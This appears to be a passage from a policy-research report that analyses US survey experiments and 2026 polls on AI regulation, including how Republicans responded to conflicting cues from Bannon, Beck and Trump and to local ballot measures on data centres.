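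The messages were about bias in AI, not catastrophe. Some explained that biased data produces biased results, and many described harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". Participants had to keep the text on screen for at least 30 seconds. They then answered questions about bias, common misconceptions, policy, how important the issue was, and whether society could solve it.

The graphs in the institute's methods supplement show modest gains in understanding. A message comparing AI bias to an echo increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 per cent when it also mentioned the interests of powerful people, but by less than 2 per cent when it did not. With 32 messages and five sets of questions, at least 160 comparisons were possible, of which about eight would pass the institute's 5 per cent threshold by chance. The graphs show no effects on policy support and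 no results by party, so they offer little guidance on persuading conservatives. The averages may also conceal how conservatives react to the references to race.

### Changing the remedy, the messenger or the wording

Two pairs of FrameWorks Institute messages came close to testing views on who should control AI. In one pair, the first message said society had a responsibility to demand rules for AI, and the second said the government had a responsibility to impose them. In the other pair, the first message called for guaranteed rights over personal data, and the second called on the government to protect those rights. All four messages involved some legal control, so a libertarian might have objected to all of them. The graphs do not show how any of these messages performed.

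Participants in the same project rated several remedies, including a right to sue companies for harm, independent audits and a new federal commission to regulate AI. They also received a warning that some of the policies might raise taxes, which polls on AI seldom mention. Everyone in the same wave rated the same list, so the answers could show which remedies Republicans prefer, but not whether proposing a right to sue rather than a commission makes them more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

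The seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* randomly varied who would write the proposed rules and whether they would be national or international. Americans preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, which suggests that the average American does not reject international control outright. But the proposals mentioned no inspectors or penalties, so they were easier to accept than a treaty with both.

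Across the seven countries, people preferred governments to firms for setting rules on AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for rules on AI in the workplace. Proposing a role for the state may therefore be easier when the subject is security, though this result is for the whole public and not specifically for people who distrust the state.

The experiment cannot test solution aversion. Participants rated the risk from AI before they saw any proposal, so the proposals could not have affected their belief in the danger. The experiment also left out AI catastrophe, although its section on warfare mentioned the fear of losing human control.

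Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, telling some participants that the information about energy came from scientists and others that it came from the news. Of the many outcomes measured, the stated source affected only a preference about refrigerators. This was a weak test of whether the messenger matters, because the texts did not name a scientist or journalist and readers had little reason to form an opinion of either. An unnamed scientist is also very different from a Republican senator who usually opposes regulation, and the questionnaire did not ask about party.

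The most direct tests seem to be missing. A limited search found no experiment that applied Campbell and Kay's design to AI catastrophe. Such an experiment would give everyone the same evidence of danger and randomly assign the proposed remedy: a state agency, liability in court or a private standard. One may exist, but none of the experiments described here used this design, varied the messenger's politics, or compared the words "regulation" and "safety standards" as names for the same rule.

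A test of three remedies would need about 394 opponents of state control for each, or 1,182 in all, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two. If researchers could not identify opponents in advance, they would have to survey about 4,700 people to find enough of them. In either case, they would have to measure belief in the danger separately from support for the remedy.

The effect of wording would be easier to test. Researchers could describe one compulsory test for AI models, with the same inspectors and fines, and call it a regulation for half the participants and a safety standard for the rest. If opponents of state control supported the "safety standard" more, the difference would be due to the name.

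## How conservatives responded when their leaders took sides on AI

In 2026, leaders whom many Republicans trust gave them opposite advice about AI. In the spring, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck called for strict controls. Trump had shown some interest in testing AI models, but in September he dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. The theory of elite cues holds that people take their opinions from leaders. If that is right, Republicans should have moved towards controls after Bannon and Beck spoke, and away from them after Trump did. However, nobody controlled who heard which message, and pollsters recorded people's party but not their views on the role of government.

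### The conservative case for controls

Bannon and Beck both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles published in March. Its demands are stronger than most of the rules pollsters had described to Republicans. It would bar anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Independent overseers would review some highly autonomous systems before development began and could prohibit them. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. Both men had previously signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute.

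Other conservative signatories included the presidents of the National Association of Evangelicals and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a think tank. They signed alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The declaration appeals to family, faith and community, and several of its passages could reassure people who distrust authority. It opposes concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", bailouts for AI companies and undue company influence over the rules. It also states that AI must not curtail freedom of speech or religion. These passages address the populist fear of collusion fairly well. They are less reassuring to a libertarian, because an overseer that could prohibit a system would have much the same power as a licensing agency.

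People could sign the declaration without believing that AI might cause human extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Some conservatives were therefore willing to accept a very strong remedy without accepting all of the claimed danger, which is the reverse of solution aversion.

Humans First, one of the organisations that endorsed the declaration, soon gave up on uniting left and right. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall with an associate of Bannon's and an organiser from the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign opposed to Trump. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives", led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint effort "just wasn't going to work"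 because left and right used different language (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). In her announcement she attacked technology billionaires who had "deplatformed President Trump" and silenced doubts about the official account of COVID-19. Her judgement that conservatives needed their own messenger is only one organiser's opinion, though she had an incentive to get it right.

In May, Humans First organised a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies asked him to require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before their release. Such a requirement amounts to licensing, which even the administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the signatories compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned of bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation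 of financial markets. They described AI companies as "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, and defined "America First" as strength, security and protection of the people.

The signatories represent some parts of Trump's coalition much better than others. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports around three dozen church leaders among them, which would be more than half of the total. Others worked for organisations already campaigning on AI, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names a member of the Future of Life Institute. Critics called Humans First a front for liberal donors, which Kremer denied. The letter shows that populists and religious conservatives can demand licensing in their own language, but it is not evidence that libertarians or free-market conservatives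 would accept licensing.

Trump himself seemed open to testing at that point. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. They were told that he was considering a plan to let the government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. About 76 per cent supported the plan and 12 per cent opposed it. The poll cannot show how much support Trump's name added, because no comparison group read about the same plan without it.

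### What Trump said from September to November

The administration had changed its tone on AI before. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. In May 2026, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" (Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026)). In June he issued an order making government testing voluntary.

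The argument became much more heated in mid-September. On the weekend of 12–13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly. One Anthropic employee had resigned, warning that AI could be out of control by the end of the following year, and another put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On Monday 14 September, Trump replied on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*, also reports that moments earlier Vance had said, more mildly, that the best way to regulate AI would be a consensus between Congress and the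 administration.

Several Republicans declined to follow Trump on AI. On 16 September, Hale's *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (2026) reported that Bannon had joined Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, in calling for more oversight. Two days later, Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relayed an MS NOW report that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took the risks of AI seriously. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) found that candidates were also split with Trump. But politicians can take a risk seriously without committing to much, and the Senate's bipartisan talks stalled that month.

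On 19 September, Trump also called the term "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and posted a poll on alternative names. Some religious supporters openly objected to one option, which used the word "supreme", because they considered it ungodly, and he moved to correct the poll the next day, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). Their objection is a small piece of evidence that they were not simply adopting his opinions.

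On 21 September Trump wrote that the people who had predicted death from global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us", and that this was an even bigger hoax. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes him as promising not to "stifle Growth" in something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in" if necessary. On 22 September he vowed that "globalists" would never control "super intelligence", Clark reported in *Trump* (2026) for the conservative website RedState.

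A week later Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their public statements, websites and reports. The order does not bind anyone else, but on 8 October he wrote that the White House considered people who kept using "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY" (Stanciuc 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*). Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos praised the new term, saying "artificial" was unflattering.

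The federal testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In November, EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* described Trump as backing voluntary safeguards and self-policing by companies.

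### Rival appeals to the same loyalties

Trump and the signatories of the May letter both promised American strength and blamed powerful people their audience distrusts. The signatories blamed technology executives, while Trump blamed an AI executive, conspirators and globalists. A populist could agree with most of either message, so the choice between them may depend on which group seems more threatening.

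Neither side emphasized limited government. The signatories wanted officials to approve models. Trump rejected new rules but boasted of the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" the government already had over AI companies, and he presented his own judgement as the safeguard. A libertarian who thinks officials should act only under clear, general laws might find a president's unlimited discretion even worse than a testing agency. Free-market conservatives, and especially accelerationists, had more reason to welcome Trump's promise of growth.

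The comparison with climate change could have the most lasting effect. Trump's post tied AI to an existing hostility between cultural groups, which Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues blame for making dangers divisive. He invited Republicans to treat AI warnings as the latest product of opponents they already distrusted on the climate, so they could reject the warnings without examining any evidence about AI or any particular rule.

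An extreme example of this distrust is *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, in which the conservative blogger Sundance (2026) accused Obama, Musk and Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture". Sundance predicted that someone would release an AI virus before the election and that the resulting emergency would bring demands for more government. A reader who believed this would not be persuaded by a real attack, because they would expect one from a political plot as well as from dangerous AI.

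### The poll taken just after Trump's attack

*Trump and AI* polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, one to two days after Trump's first post. Among Republicans, 73 per cent put safety before innovation in AI, while 18 per cent put innovation first. Of these Republicans, 77 per cent approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy.

The published results of the September poll do not name the pollster. Their layout closely matches AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026), the results of a January survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's poll in support of the declaration also drew likely voters from web panels and weighted them similarly. A group that favours AI safety rules probably commissioned the September poll, but these similarities do not prove it. The September poll's main question was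 at least short and offered both answers.

Republicans' approval of Trump's AI policy was 37 points lower than their approval of his presidency overall, nearly all because many were unsure about the policy rather than opposed to it. Forty-two per cent were unsure about his AI policy, while none were recorded as unsure about his work overall. Only 18 per cent disapproved of his AI policy, fewer than the 23 per cent who disapproved of his presidency overall. Among Republicans with an opinion, 69 per cent approved of the AI policy (40 out of 58), 8 points below his overall rating.

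Democrats seem to have been judging Trump himself, since 4 per cent approved of his AI policy, the same share who approved of his presidency. Among independents, 32 per cent approved of his overall work but only 15 per cent approved of his AI policy, and another 36 per cent were unsure about the policy. The gap between the parties was 73 points on Trump's presidency and 36 on his AI policy, so AI had not yet divided voters nearly as much as Trump had.

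### Before and after

A change in answers to the same question is much better evidence than a difference between two differently worded polls. Four of the questions that pollsters repeated in 2026 bear on these events.

| Question | Who answered | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Republicans | 53% (February–March) | 58% (June–July) |
| Trump has handled AI poorly | All adults | 50% (March) | 57% (by 14 September) |
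| Government needs to regulate AI | Likely voters | 61% (March) | 64% (16–20 September) |
| Unfavourable view of AI | All Americans | 51% (September) | 45% (1–5 October) |

Only the first question, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, has separate results for Republicans. The declaration and the May letter both appeared around the time of the center's first survey or between its first and second. The 5-point rise is consistent with Bannon and his allies having persuaded a few people, but it is within the margin of error. Most Republicans had probably never heard of either document.

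Trump's September posts could not have caused the rise in criticism of him. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) appeared on 14 September, the day he attacked Amodei, so its interviews must have taken place earlier. With about 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error on the change would be between 4 and 5 points, so the 7-point rise is probably real.

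Other polls on Trump's handling of AI are consistent with an early decline in approval. In July, Puck (2026) found 30 per cent approving and 47 per cent disapproving, so approval was 39 per cent among voters who took a side. That share was 29 per cent in the UMass poll, 27 per cent on 15 and 16 September, and 32 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that EconoTimes reported in November. The polls used different samples and wording, which could account for much of the apparent fall. But there is no sign that voters with an opinion became still more critical after Trump's campaign against the warnings.

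The third question in the table, from Rasmussen Reports, was asked in the days immediately after his attack. Demand for regulation had risen slightly since March. However, the result is for all likely voters, so a rise among Democrats could have offset a fall among Republicans.

AI became more popular around the time Trump was promoting it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views rose from 42 to 46 per cent while unfavourable views fell from 51 to 45. Republicans were more favourable than the public overall in October. Trump may have contributed, but according to the same report, people were hearing both good and bad news about AI. People can also like the technology and still want rules for it.

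Fox News asked nearly the same question about safety as the September poll. In the Fox poll, from May or earlier, 77 per cent of Republican voters would put protecting the public before promoting innovation, compared with 73 per cent of Republicans who chose safety in September. Hardly anyone was undecided in the Fox poll, whereas 10 per cent of Republicans in September were not sure. Among Republicans who chose a side in September, 80 per cent chose safety, so the two polls give no reason to think that Republicans had moved away from it.

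### What the timing allows one to infer

The September poll was taken too soon after Trump's post to measure his full influence. If half of Republicans had heard about the post by the time of the interviews, and one in ten of those changed their answer to match his position, support for putting safety first would have fallen by 5 points. If this poll and an earlier one each included about 380 Republicans, the margin of error on the change between them would be about 6 points, so a 5-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

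Republican support for AI safety did not collapse as soon as Trump dismissed the need for guardrails. In a poll taken a day or two later, most Republicans put safety before innovation, so they had not simply adopted his view. But they might have thought the two positions were compatible, because a Republican who trusts Trump to keep AI safe can agree that safety comes first and see no need for a law. In the same poll, 28 per cent of Republicans thought that safety was already Trump's priority.

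Trump's new name for AI, "superintelligence", will make later polls harder to compare with earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute found in February that 69 per cent of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*). The word then meant a system far more capable than people. If a pollster repeated the question now, some respondents might think it was about banning ChatGPT, and support could fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

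By late September, Democrats and Republicans clearly differed on some questions. Ortutay and Sanders report a poll in which most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, with Democrats 22 percentage points more likely to say so than Republicans. Elite cues are one possible explanation for the gap, and there are at least five others.

Most of the change in opinion may have been among Democrats. In Pew's surveys, worry about AI was already rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans between 2023 and 2025, well before the declaration or Trump's posts. Democrats also had their own signals to follow in September, from Obama, Sanders and others.

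People may also have been judging how things were going under Trump. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat becomes president, even if leaders in both parties keep saying the same things about AI.

Events could have changed opinion directly, without cues from politicians. Signatories of a letter from ARI (2026) called July's break-in at Hugging Face a warning shot and urged the administration to investigate. Resignations and warnings at Anthropic followed in September. Democrats may have found this news more convincing because they trusted the people who reported it.

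Party membership may have changed too, since only 37 per cent of likely voters approved of Trump's presidency in mid-September. Some of the Republicans most worried about AI may have stopped calling themselves Republicans.

The wording of the question may account for part of the gap between the parties. They were only 7 points apart in mid-September when asked about safety and innovation, but comparing that figure with the later one on speed would give the false impression that they had moved apart within two weeks.

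Polls on which party people trust to handle AI are similarly hard to interpret. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll, published on 15 September, in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats on the issue. Most of the poll's interviews must have taken place before Trump's attack on Amodei. A week after the poll was published, Rasmussen reported a significant Democratic advantage, and in early October Navigator Research found a small one, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Republicans may have lost their lead because of Trump's posts, but three pollsters using different samples and wording could also get results this far apart without any change in opinion. None of the three polls shows that Republicans changed their own views.

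A convincing test would interview the same Republicans before and after a leader spoke and record who had heard the statement. People who follow the news closely would be more likely to have heard it, though, and they differ from people who don't. An experiment that randomly showed some Republicans Trump's statement, others Bannon's, and the rest neither would avoid that problem and could be run at any time.

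### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

Republican voters already disagreed with Trump about data centres. In the UMass Poll, 52 per cent of Republicans opposed having one in their own community and 18 per cent supported it. Even among Trump's strongest supporters, 42 per cent were opposed and 25 per cent in favour. In *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, Stan (2026) cites another September poll that put Republican opposition at 47 per cent, and points out that this does not fit Trump's claim that the backlash was a Democratic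 hoax.

Loyalty to Trump was associated with greater acceptance of data centres, as the theory of elite cues predicts. Opponents of data centres outnumbered supporters by 34 percentage points among Republicans. Even among Trump's strongest backers, opponents led by 17 points, although he had heavily promoted construction. His opinion may have more influence on how people see the danger from AI models, which is harder for them to judge than the effects of a large building nearby.

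A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for controlling AI, because most objections concern the building. People in the UMass poll mentioned natural resources, land use, local disruption and utility bills, as well as distrust of AI and its makers. Someone worried about her electricity bill would probably object just as much to an aluminium smelter. Building the data centre in the next county would solve her problem, but the same AI model would still exist.

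A person who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome a local data centre because government inspectors could visit it, unlike one in a country that allowed no inspections. An accelerationist might vote against a project because it was badly located or publicly subsidised. None of these votes gave officials the power to test a model, require an incident report or order a shutdown.

The votes are better evidence of people's attitudes to local government than of their attitudes to AI safety. A strict libertarian would oppose restricting what a company may build on its own land, because that is state control of private activity. But many conservatives who distrust the federal government evidently accept such control when their neighbours exercise it and they can see what it protects. Supporters of AI rules could take some encouragement from this, but frontier models affect people everywhere, and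 a town council cannot regulate them.

The results also come from places where someone cared enough to put a measure on the ballot, so they cannot represent the whole country. The totals do not show how Republicans voted either, although local returns could sometimes establish the minimum share who opposed data centres. Suppose a Republican candidate for Congress won 65 per cent of the vote in a town where 70 per cent of the same voters opposed data centres. At least 35 per cent of the voters must have done both, which is more than half of the Republican's supporters. This would still not show how many of them wanted any control on AI itself.
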